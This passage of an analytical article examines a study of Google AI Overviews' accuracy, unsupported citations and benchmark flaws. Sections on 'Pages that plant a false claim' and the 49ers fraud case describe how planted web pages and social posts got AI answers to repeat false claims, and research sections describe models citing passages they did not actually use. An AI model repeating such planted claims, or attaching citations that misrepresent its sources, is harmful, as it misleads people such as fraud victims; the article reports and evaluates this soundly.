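Oumi probably has the data to sort the wrong answers by cause. If the linked text supports a wrong answer, the error probably came from the page. If it doesn't, the model probably introduced the error. But Webb's published counts combine the answer with every side detail in the overview, so outsiders can't separate errors in the answer from errors in the details. The best evidence is a handful of cases that journalists have described in detail, which show what can go wrong but not how often.

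### Vague and contradictory pages

One AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, and linked to three flawed sources. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter had photos of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia's article gave both years, according to the Miami Herald reprint.

The mistake most likely came from Wikipedia, but the overview didn't mention that the two dates conflicted. Someone who opened all three links would have had a reason to doubt 1987 but no good way to tell which date was right. A report in Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* from the day after the opening would have settled the question, but the overview didn't link to it.

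### Good pages, wrong answers

Sometimes Google's system finds the right page but still gives a wrong answer. For the question about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees since 1998. But according to the overview, there was no record of his induction.

The Decoder describes another case, a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a suitable tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

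Better sources would not have prevented either mistake. The model may have received only part of the Hall of Fame's list, or it may have received Ma's name and failed to use it, and an outsider can't tell which. Readers can at least catch these errors easily, because the linked page gives the right answer.

### Hulk Hogan's death

The Times opened its article with a mistake that was not part of Oumi's test. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He hadn't known about Hogan's death, and asked Google when it had happened. The overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A *Daily Mail* article directly beneath it had the headline "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

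Hogan had died that July. Google's search engine had the information, since the article appeared on the same page of results. Either the system didn't give the model any such article, or the model didn't use it. Perhaps the model relied on its training data, which may have ended before Hogan's death.

The Ma and Hogan overviews both stated that something did not exist. A system that reads only a few pages risks being wrong when it makes such a statement, because its search may have missed the evidence. The statement is also hard to support with a link. No short passage can prove that there are no credible reports of Hogan's death, though a single article can prove that he died.

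The Hogan mistake could not have shown up in Oumi's test because every SimpleQA question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The 9% error rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy on recent news. Google says it holds back overviews on fast-changing topics, which should help, but Punwasi still got one.

### Facebook and Reddit as sources

Oumi counted 5,380 sources cited in the overviews it analysed. Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. The Times reported that accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%.

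The two-point gap is too small to show that Facebook makes the answers worse. If the figures come from the 1,609 February overviews that Webb describes, 7% of the 137 inaccurate ones is about ten overviews. At the 5% rate, it would have been about seven, a difference of about three overviews. The 95% margin of error on the gap is more than four points either way.

A bigger gap wouldn't be strong evidence that Facebook caused the errors either. Google's system may cite Facebook mainly when better pages are scarce, and questions with few good pages are harder to answer whatever the system cites. In the Marley example, the Facebook post contained no opening date, so it almost certainly wasn't the source of the 1987 date. Even if Facebook had caused all ten of those errors, removing them would only have lowered the error rate from 8.5% to 7.9%.

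The ranking is also a crude measure of quality, because Facebook hosts the official pages of museums and town councils as well as rumours. The Decoder suggests that Google may have an incentive to favour sites that are less likely to sue over the use of their content, but offers no evidence that Google favours them. Xu and colleagues examined the credibility of cited sources in a much larger study.

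### Pages that plant a false claim

People can also cause mistakes in AI Overviews on purpose. Lily Ray, a search consultant and a vice president at the marketing agency Amsive, told the Times that anyone who wants to be known as a world expert only has to write a blog post claiming to be one.

Ray gave the same tip to Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, who tested it with a silly, harmless claim. Germain described the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On a personal website with little traffic, Germain published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented championship in South Dakota. The ranking put Germain first, followed by a mix of real reporters, who had agreed to appear, and fictional ones.

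Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating Germain's made-up claim. Google's answer ranked Germain first among half a dozen journalists and cited the victory in South Dakota. Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, an AI Overview presented a fictional Portland sergeant as a real person.

The weakness is greatest on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, because a false page may be the only one that matches the search, leaving the system nothing to compare it with. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take Germain's title with an article about another made-up contest, but failed. By then Germain's version had also appeared in several blog posts and in a BBC article that described it as false. Germain thinks this extra coverage is probably why the first hoax held up, which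 would mean that even an article debunking the claim helped it.

An overview presents the journalist's boast as Google's answer. Ordinary search results would have included the same false page, but readers would have seen whose website it was. Germain said that someone who finds a journalist's own site calling that journalist the world's best might suspect bias.

A check like Oumi's would not catch the hoax behind the hot-dog answer. The answer was well supported, since the linked page contained exactly what the overview repeated, and HallOumi++ cannot detect that a source is a hoax. The accuracy test wouldn't catch such hoaxes either, because OpenAI kept only questions whose answers came from at least two different websites, and nobody has much reason to plant a false date for an engineering award. Planted pages therefore probably account for few of the 137 errors, and the 91% score doesn't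 show how well Google resists manipulation.

Germain also found serious examples, in which AI tools drew on a fake study that a company had posted about a medical product and on sponsored content about personal finance. In ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), Justin Elliott describes looking into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a Texas company whose website listed more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. Elliott's team found no trace of the executives, and the company's Texas phone numbers also appeared online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

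The company is legally registered, but almost everything on the site appears to be fictional. AI Overviews still described the business as genuine and named it as a recent winner of an industry award. Whoever made the site may not have had Google's AI in mind. False statements in Overviews can also harm real companies, which is the subject of a court case in Munich.

### The man who wasn't a 49er

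The most serious case so far is criminal. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice with wire fraud and conspiracy. Love allegedly met women through dating apps, posed as a San Francisco 49ers player or a rich property investor, and persuaded them to put money into investments that didn't exist. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026) reports that investigators have identified 26 victims and about $1.3 million in payments. The complaint is only an accusation. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the NFL and the 49ers both told investigators they had never employed Love.

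Some of the women grew suspicious and sensibly looked Love up online, but the results sometimes made his lie more convincing. His false social media posts had led "search engines and artificial intelligence" to occasionally identify him as a real 49ers player, according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

The *Los Angeles Times* made the connection to Google, which the quoted passage doesn't name. It found that Love had posted a screenshot of an AI Overview describing him as a 49ers wide receiver. "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google," Love said in the post, as Revolt reports. It isn't clear that Love set out to influence the overviews. He may have meant the posts only for the women who saw them, and Google's answer may have helped him by accident. Either way, he could now point to what looked like an independent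 source.

### Google's reply, and a change to its rules

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that Google's AI features rely on the same protections that keep "the overwhelming majority of spam" out of search results. He said most of the examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

That defence is fair for the hot dogs. Google's search trends data for the topic is a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. But it doesn't fit the fraud case, in which people searched for a man they were dating and had good reason to want a correct answer. Few other people would have searched for his name, and a false page has the least competition in rare searches. Google used a similar defence in 2024, after the advice about glue and rocks, when a spokesperson blamed "generally very uncommon queries", according to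 Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*.

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers in Search, PPC Land (2026) reported. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier wording did not mention AI, according to Gizmodo. Google says it was already enforcing these rules, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* notes. Under the policy, Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results.

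*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) covers Cornell Tech research on why it is hard to stop manipulation at the source. The fraud case suggests one reason. Love's false claims were on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, and Google is unlikely to drop those sites from its results because of one man's posts.

There is some evidence that the simplest kind of self-promotion often fails. Lily Ray ran 100 searches for business software and looked at the Google AI answers that cited a "best of" page on which a company had ranked itself first. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, 83% of those answers left that company out of their recommendations. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, having spent much of the year working with companies that Google had penalised.

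The other 17% of answers did recommend the company that had ranked itself first. There are many pages about software to compare, so Ray's result doesn't show what Google's system would do with a false claim about a person or company that nobody else has written about.

### Same search, different answer

Any of the wrong answers above might have been right a few seconds later, because Google's system may write a new overview for each search.

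The answers vary partly because language models typically choose words with some randomness. A model writes one small piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates how probable each possible next piece is. The software then picks among them. If the sources for the Marley question left the model with a 60% probability for 1987 and 40% for 1986, about two searches in five would show the right year, 1986. Later words depend on earlier ones, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different conclusion. The answer can also change if Google retrieves different pages or sends the question to a different model.

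The margin of error for the overall score allows for this kind of luck, so a test with one answer per question still gives a fair estimate of how often a single search produces a correct answer.

But the score doesn't show whether Google's system gets the same questions wrong every time or makes errors at random. Oumi's test would give about 91% if the system always got 91% of the questions right and always got the other 9% wrong. It would also give about 91% if every question had a 91% chance of a right answer each time someone asked it. In the first case, searching again would never help. In the second, two searches for the same question would produce one right and one wrong answer 16% of the time, which would at least warn the reader. After five searches for each question, only 62% of the questions would have been answered correctly every time, compared with 91% in the first case. The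 truth is presumably somewhere in between, with easy questions that the system almost never gets wrong and others, like Marley's, that it may get right on one search and wrong on the next.

This also affects the comparison between October and February. If each of the 158 shared questions had a 91% chance of a right answer in both rounds, about 26 answers would switch between right and wrong even if Google's system hadn't changed. A question that Google got wrong in October and right in February is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 was better at answering it.

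Oumi could find out by running each question several times in the same week. That would require many thousands more automated searches, which Google's spam policies forbid without its permission.

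## Why can an answer be right when its links do not support it?

If a correct fact isn't in the linked text, Google's model got it from somewhere else. The imagined overview, for example, mentions Michio Sugeno's work on fuzzy logic but links only to a bare list of award winners. The model may have learned about that work in training. Google's system may have retrieved a page about Sugeno's career without showing a link to it. It may have written the sentence first and then attached the list as the closest match it could find. The page with the list may include a short biography further down, outside the highlighted passage. Or the model may have guessed a plausible detail that happened to be true.

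Oumi's test can't distinguish a correct answer supported by another source from a lucky guess, because its judge model received only the finished overview and the linked passages. The difference matters to readers because they can find a biography further down the page in a few seconds, whereas a lucky guess gives them no reason to trust the next answer.

### How Google picks the links

Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners, in November 2026, nine months after Oumi's second round. Schwartz (2026) quotes the main steps it describes in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant to the query and give the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. It writes the answer using the results, then "cites and links to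 the pages that support the information in the response", which Google calls corroboration. Finally, Google's systems choose which supporting links to show, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and varied sources.

The words "and then" suggest that Google matches at least some links to the text after the model has written it. Google's earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, similarly describes models identifying more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". A link in an overview is therefore more like a reference that a writer looks up afterwards to back up a sentence than a footnote recording where a fact came from.

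Looking for sources after writing an answer should make overviews look better supported, because the system picks pages that agree with it. But when no single page supports a whole sentence, the system may pick one that supports only part of it. The list of winners matches Sugeno's name, the award and the year, so a matching system could easily choose it even though it doesn't mention fuzzy logic. Google hasn't published how often this happens.

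A link's position can also make it hard to tell which sentence it is meant to support. Links used to be grouped at the end of an answer or in a side panel, according to PPC Land's *google adds 5 outbound link features to ai mode and ai overviews*. Google has since begun placing them beside the relevant text, which should at least make the connection clear.

### Pages that Google used but did not show

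Google's document confirms that the visible links are a selection. Some direct evidence also suggests that overviews had hidden sources at the time of the test. *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026), by the search marketing agency RESONEO, describes a browser extension the agency built to inspect the data behind Google's results pages. In February 2026, the month of Oumi's second round, that data included the addresses of pages that had apparently informed an overview but were not shown to the searcher. By July Google had stopped sending these addresses, and the ones that remained matched the displayed links one for one. Overviews may still have hidden sources, but outsiders can no longer see them.

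Web Guide, another Google feature, gives an idea of how large the gap can be. This experiment sorts search results into themes and shows how many pages it analysed and how many it selected. For the search "what is a sd card", it analysed 21 pages and displayed 12. In the largest searches that RESONEO ran, it analysed between 141 and 166 pages and displayed about half of them. It also cited some pages in its text without displaying them among the results.

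That proportion doesn't apply to AI Overviews, which retrieve pages through a separate channel. But if an overview drew on even one page it didn't display, a true and well-sourced claim could look unsupported to Oumi.

### The highlighted passage and the rest of the page

Oumi's judge checked each overview against the linked fragments, page titles and addresses, on the assumption that Gemini had read nothing else. Google's document does not support that assumption. It describes the model receiving snippets from the ranked results, but Google does not say that these are the passages its links later highlight.

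If Gemini was given more text than Oumi assumed, Oumi's figures overstate how often links fail to support an answer. Suppose a link highlights a sentence on a museum's website that gives the museum's opening year, and the next paragraph gives its street address. The page would support an overview that states both facts, but Oumi's judge would find no support for the address.

Oumi found 57% of the correct February overviews ungrounded, with roughly 1,400 unsupported claims among them. By a rough calculation, that share would fall to about half if a quarter of those claims had support elsewhere on the linked pages, independently of one another, and below 40% if half did. Xu and colleagues checked claims against full pages, which may partly explain why they found much less missing support than Oumi did.

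The same uncertainty applies when Webb calls the one-third of claims that lacked support "hallucinated". Webb defines a hallucination as a claim not supported by the information given to the model. Oumi didn't know what that information was, so it could only count claims that were missing from the linked passages.

Google also says it checks responses and links for accuracy before showing them. RESONEO's summary of Google's earlier documentation lists a step that checks whether the sources support the text after it is written. If Google was running such a check in February, it let through hundreds of overviews that HallOumi++ rejected. Google's standard may be more lenient than Oumi's, or its check may compare the answer with everything the system retrieved rather than only the linked pages.

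### Answers from memory

A language model can also state a fact that it learned in training, even if the retrieved pages don't contain it. Gemini 3 learned many such facts, since most of its answers were right even when Google tested it without the search engine.

Google's descriptions of AI Overviews don't rule out answers that come from the model's training rather than from the linked pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, from March 2025, says overviews are built to surface information that is "backed up by top web results". An internal Google explainer that became a court exhibit says they "only" surface such information. But a page can back up a fact that the model learned in training. Leaked instructions for Gemini, which RESONEO quotes from an analysis by the search consultant Dan Petrovic, are stricter: "Never use your internal knowledge to answer the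 user's question." It isn't clear whether Google gives this instruction to the models that write overviews, and models don't always follow instructions.

Researchers call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used that source to produce it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains how a citation can be correct but unfaithful. A model that already has the answer can write it, then search the retrieved passages for one that supports it, and cite that passage.

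*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the finished text gives no sign of this, because a model can write the same sentence with the same citation either way. The paper looks for the difference inside the model by altering its internal calculations to see which parts affect the citations.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the sources instead. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and found a fact, typically a date, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that fact with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it now gave the false fact, and on memory if it still gave the original.

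Six small open models gave 1.2% to 15.7% of their answers from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as when they had used the passages. So a model can give the right date from memory and cite a passage that has a different date.

The exact rates depend on the experiment. The largest model relied on memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was only 2 to 5 years off, compared with 17.6% when it was off by more than a century. The experiment did not test Gemini, and it covered only facts that the passages stated outright. When the passages don't contain the answer, memory may be the only source of a right one, so models probably rely on it more often.

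Germain's hot-dog hoax unintentionally worked a little like this experiment. The championship in South Dakota never happened and Germain's page about it was only a day old, so no model could have learned about it in training, and the answer must have come from the page. Repeating this with Oumi's questions would mean editing the pages that Google retrieves, which only Google can do on a large scale.

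Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support checker on the answers, and it did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from memory. They argue that no such checker can do better, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument for ordinary searches, where the pages usually contain the right answer. It is less convincing for their own experiment, because they had removed the right date from every passage, and a careful checker should have detected that it was missing.

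In Oumi's test, HallOumi++ would therefore count a fact from Gemini's memory as supported whenever a linked passage happened to agree with it. The number of unsupported claims may thus understate how often Gemini relies on memory, or overstate it if many of those claims came from pages or passages that Oumi didn't see.

### Details that nobody asked for

When someone asks for a date, the answer often includes a sentence or two of background. Unsupported claims are most likely to appear there, because Google's system searched for the date and may not have retrieved anything about the background. The model can fill it in from memory or write something that sounds plausible. If Sugeno won an award for computing research, "known for work on fuzzy logic" is a natural way to continue the sentence, whether or not any page mentions it.

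Oumi probably has the best evidence on this. One of HallOumi++'s labels is "embellishment", so Oumi could count how many unsupported claims were embellishments. Webb gives no counts for any of the labels.

Google's own research hints that Gemini models tend to say more than their rivals. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google published in December 2025, includes a set of questions about pictures. Gemini 3 Pro's answers covered the essential facts 68% of the time, compared with 60% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But only 57% of Gemini's answers avoided contradicting the known facts, compared with 65% of GPT-5's. A model that makes more claims is more likely to include the one the grader checks for, and also more likely to include one that is wrong. However, questions about pictures are very different from web searches, and this test didn't involve links.

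### Why might a stronger model support its answers less?

In the Times's figures, answers improved while the ungrounded share rose from 37% to 56%. Google's researchers found a similar pattern when they compared two generations of Gemini in FACTS. These are the percentages of answers that passed, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| FACTS test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
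| Answering with a search tool | 63.9 | 83.8 |
| Answering from memory | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| Answering from a supplied document | 74.2 | 69.0 |

The memory test has closed-book questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search test has harder questions that often need several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. In the document test, the model must write a long answer using only the text it is given. Gemini 3 Pro was much better on the memory and search tests but about 5 points worse on the document test, a larger drop than chance would explain.

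One possible reason is that a model with a better memory needs its sources less. Abbas and colleagues found some evidence for this in five sizes of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest model relied on memory for 1.2% of answers and the largest for 13.3%. The three sizes in between had rates of 6.5% to 8.3%, which were hard to tell apart.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The other models almost never did this. It would be useful in an AI Overview. If a page gave 1987 for the opening of the Marley museum, the overview could correct it to 1986. Oumi would then have graded the overview correct but ungrounded, unless another link gave 1986.

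A stronger model may also answer more questions. In the FACTS search test, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 12.6% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only 4.4%. If the extra answers are mostly to questions where the search results contain little relevant information, a model that answers more often will produce more right answers and more unsupported ones. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, each one also had more chances to include an unsupported claim.

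FACTS can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether any of them applies to AI Overviews. Google often uses the lighter Flash models for overviews, while the table compares two Pro models. The search test used Brave's search engine instead of Google's, and the document test doesn't involve choosing links. An answer can also fail the document test for being too vague to be useful, so unsupported claims may not account for all of the 5-point drop.

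The rest of the leaderboard is also evidence that a better memory does not generally make grounding worse. Among its 15 models, those with higher memory scores tended, if anything, to do slightly better on the document test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.7 on memory, but its 69.9 on the document test was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score. The drop between the two Pro models may have more to do with how Google trained Gemini 3 than with how much the model remembers.

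## Do Google's objections to the test hold?

Google rejected Oumi's findings. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes", according to the Miami Herald reprint of the Times article. Google later told Ortiz that Oumi had used "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors". It also said SimpleQA's questions don't reflect what people search for.

SimpleQA does contain errors, but probably too few to explain most of the answers that Oumi marked wrong. Google's complaint that the questions are unusual is stronger, because a score on obscure facts doesn't measure accuracy on everyday searches, which could be lower or higher.

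Google's other complaint, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, also applies to Google's own work. According to Webb, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The Google researchers who made that selection, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), graded answers with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

### How many reference answers are faulty?

The Times reported Google's complaint about errors in SimpleQA without saying how many there are. OpenAI had estimated this when it published the set.

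It picked 1,000 finished questions at random and had a third trainer answer them. A ChatGPT model checked the trainer's answers against the reference answers and marked 56 wrong. Wei and colleagues then read all 56 and found that the model had misgraded 15, which left 41 wrong answers.

The trainer caused 13 of those. Seven answers were incomplete, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month, and six contradicted the page the trainer had cited. The other 28 disagreements came from problems in SimpleQA, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

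Most of the typical faults were not plain mistakes. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Sometimes good sources disagreed, as two websites did about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers, such as one about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

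The estimate rests on 28 cases in 1,000, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 4% because of sampling error alone. The check would also miss an error that all three trainers made, for example because they had all read the same mistaken Wikipedia article.

### What that does to a 9% error rate

Suppose that 3% of the questions behind Oumi's February score were faulty. The true error rate could then be anywhere from about 6% to about 12%. It would be about 6% if Google answered all the faulty questions well but GPT-5 marked those answers wrong because they didn't match the reference answers. It would be about 12% if Google's answers to all of them were wrong in the same way as the reference answers, so GPT-5 marked them correct.

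The lower end is more plausible. If a question has two right answers, an overview is graded unfairly only when it gives the one that differs from the reference answer. A mistake stays hidden only if the overview repeats an error in the reference answer, which could happen if both came from the same bad page. If half of the faulty questions produced an unfair "incorrect" and none hid a mistake, the error rate would be about 7%.

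Faulty questions can't easily explain the improvement from October to February, since Oumi used the same reference answers both times. They also have little effect on the finding that most correct answers were ungrounded, because HallOumi++ didn't use the reference answers.

Oumi could narrow the range by having a person check the 137 Google answers marked wrong and a sample of those marked right. That would take a few days at most. Neither Oumi nor the Times has published such a check.

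### How well do people do on the same questions?

The third trainer's results provide a rough human baseline, which Oumi's test lacked. The trainer scored 94.4% before any corrections, compared with 91% for the February overviews. Excluding grading mistakes and faulty questions, the trainer made 13 errors in 1,000 questions, or 1.3%. Even if every faulty question had counted against Google unfairly, Google's error rate would be about 6%, more than four times the trainer's.

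But this comparison favors people, because OpenAI kept only questions on which the first two trainers agreed and at least one of its own models failed. The questions were therefore easy for people to look up but hard for AI models to answer from memory.

The trainers were also doing this as a job and had to find and cite a source. Someone who glances at the first search result on a phone would presumably make more mistakes. A fairer baseline would come from giving ordinary searchers the same questions and a results page without an overview.

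### Google's cleaned-up questions

Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified because they thought the original SimpleQA had too many wrong answers, repeated questions and questions on the same few subjects. They removed more than three-quarters of the questions in stages and tracked how well Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining ones from memory. Their score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its score is almost the same as its plain accuracy.

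| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
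| Accept a range of values for some numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

When the researchers checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources, they dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%). That is four times OpenAI's estimate and seems to support the phrase "full of errors".

Part of the gap comes from the order of the stages. When the researchers chose between questions from the same page or between similar ones, and when they balanced the topics, they favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong. This preference for hard questions also favoured those with wrong reference answers, which look very hard because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

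This can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's estimate implies about 120 faulty questions in all of SimpleQA. Google removed 72% of the set, mostly for other reasons, and then dropped another 145 questions from what was left. Either OpenAI's estimate is too low or Google applied a stricter standard.

Google's standard was stricter in one respect, because it removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer, even if a careful reader could work out which was right. The question about the Bob Marley Museum might be removed under this standard, even though a newspaper report from the time settles it. But a search engine that writes answers also has to handle conflicting pages. Dropping such questions makes sense in a test of memory, but in a test of search it would remove some of the most important cases.

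The scores in the table also suggest that many of the 145 questions had usable reference answers. By a rough calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the reference answer on at least a third of them, and it would rarely have matched a wrong one.

It is very unlikely that 12% of Oumi's questions had wrong reference answers, enough to account in principle for all 137 of Google's errors. The third trainer's answers agreed with about 96% of the reference answers once the grading mistakes were fixed, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports that its V3.1-Terminus model scored 96.8% on SimpleQA when it could use tools. A person and a model could hardly have matched so many reference answers if 12% of them were wrong. DeepSeek's score is the weaker evidence of the two, because OpenAI published SimpleQA online with its answers, and a model that can search the web might find them.

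Some numerical answers may also have been graded unfairly. One SimpleQA question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 was marked incorrect under OpenAI's original grading instructions, which required the last significant figure to match. Google's version accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. This kind of change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points. Webb doesn't publish the instructions that Oumi gave GPT-5, so some of the 137 errors may be numbers that were only slightly off.

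### Oumi's reply, and why it falls short

Webb replies that cleaner questions would have made little difference, because Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are within about 3 percentage points of each other. If thousands of faulty questions were lowering the scores, the gap would probably be bigger.

But Google's selection process partly explains why the scores are so close. Fixing the questions and the grading raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve, and the score fell to 55.6. Haas and colleagues say that, across the models they tested, the effects of cleaning up the questions and deliberately choosing harder ones roughly cancelled out.

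Removing 73 questions that the model almost certainly got right explains almost all of the drop. A score of 58.4% on 1,073 questions is about 627 correct answers. Without those 73, about 554 out of 1,000 remain, or 55.4%. Similar scores on the two sets therefore don't show that the errors in SimpleQA are harmless.

Webb also asks whether Oumi can fairly be criticised for not testing Google's product on questions chosen by Google, and leaves readers to decide. Google has an interest in how its products score, but it published its method and questions, and Epoch AI uses the same set for its rankings. The set also isn't obviously tilted towards Gemini, because the researchers favoured questions that an older Gemini model and one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic had got wrong.

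A better reply would have been that SimpleQA Verified, the set of questions Google's spokesperson recommended, is unsuitable for testing a search product. Haas and colleagues, who are researchers at Google, say that models with tools such as search score nearly perfectly on it, and that testers should use it only to measure what a model remembers.

Their remark about near-perfect scores is also awkward for Google, because it suggests that a good model with a search tool can find almost all of these facts. If so, 91% would be a disappointing result for the company with the world's best-known search engine. The difference may arise because an overview has to appear within seconds and often comes from a lighter model, while a model in a benchmark test may be able to take longer and search repeatedly.

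Oumi could test Google's objection without running new searches. SimpleQA Verified has 23% of the original questions, so around 370 of the 1,609 February overviews probably answer questions that Google has checked. Oumi could grade those overviews again with Google's corrected answers and number ranges. Google would be largely right that bad questions caused the errors if the overviews scored 97%, and wrong if they still scored about 91%. The margin of error on 370 questions is about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish these results.

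### Does anyone search for this?

SimpleQA's questions are strange. Haas and colleagues found 119 that ask when towns in Colombia were founded, such as Motavita in 1816 and Turbo in 1840. Eight ask about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven ask for the season and episode in which something happened on *South Park*. The researchers suspect that the same person wrote many of the similar questions, perhaps to get through the work quickly.

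The Colombian towns don't distort Oumi's result much. They make up 2.7% of SimpleQA, which would be about 44 of the February overviews. Google's error rate on the rest would be about 6% if it got all 44 wrong, and just under 9% if it got them all right. But the result is slightly less certain than 1,609 unrelated questions would make it, because Google may misread the same list of founding dates for several towns.

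The bigger problem is that OpenAI chose the questions because they were hard. Most people ask Google easier things, such as the capital of Australia or the boiling point of water. Thousands of pages answer these questions, the model probably learned the answers in training, and one bad page is unlikely to matter, so overviews probably get them right well over 91% of the time. The difference in accuracy may be small, though, because a search engine can probably find most of SimpleQA's answers easily too.

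Other everyday searches are harder than SimpleQA's questions. SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers don't change, so it leaves out recent news, such as Hulk Hogan's death, and facts that go out of date, such as prices and opening hours.

SimpleQA also leaves out questions without a single short answer, such as whether it is safe to take two medicines together. A good answer depends on the dose and the patient, and an overview can get every fact right and still mislead by leaving out a warning. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model that is good at short factual answers is also good at long ones.

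SimpleQA's questions are also worded more precisely than real searches. They specify exactly what answer is wanted, down to the day, month and year, whereas real people type a few words. After the advice about glue and rocks in 2024, Google published a post, *AI Overviews*, that attributed errors to misread queries, misread web pages and a shortage of good information. SimpleQA probably has a higher share of questions with little good information than real searches do, but its precise wording should make misread queries rare.

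In 2024 Google promised tighter controls on AI Overviews about health and said it would avoid showing overviews for fast-moving news where possible, The Decoder reported. SimpleQA can't show how well these measures work.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz that Google's point about unusual questions was "somewhat valid", but that tests by outsiders are still essential because companies have a conflict of interest. Sap is particularly worried about wrong answers to health questions, and says they are hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. Oumi doesn't have that information. Xu and colleagues got around part of the problem by using searches trending on Google.

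The 9% is an error rate for obscure, precisely worded questions with fixed answers, and it can't be adjusted to give a rate for ordinary use. Google's objection would be much more persuasive if the company also gave an accuracy figure for real searches.

### Where the 28% came from

The Times answered Google partly with Google's own data. It wrote that Google had published results similar to Oumi's, and that in Google's analysis Gemini 3 "produced information that was incorrect 28% of the time".

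That figure almost certainly comes from the results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In a table from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, the model scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which leaves 27.9%. The table labels the test "Parametric knowledge", meaning facts stored in the model's parameters. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) also reports the 72.1% and describes SimpleQA Verified as a test of what models know by themselves.

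This was a closed-book test, so the model had to answer without looking anything up, while AI Overviews can use Google's search results. If Google's search engine helps at all, the overviews should score much higher than 72%, and they did.

The two tests differ in other ways too. Google used the 1,000 questions that it had deliberately made harder, while Oumi's 91% covers only the questions for which it got an overview with usable links. The 28% is also a result for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the official summary of the model, lists AI Mode but not AI Overviews among the places where people could use the model at launch.

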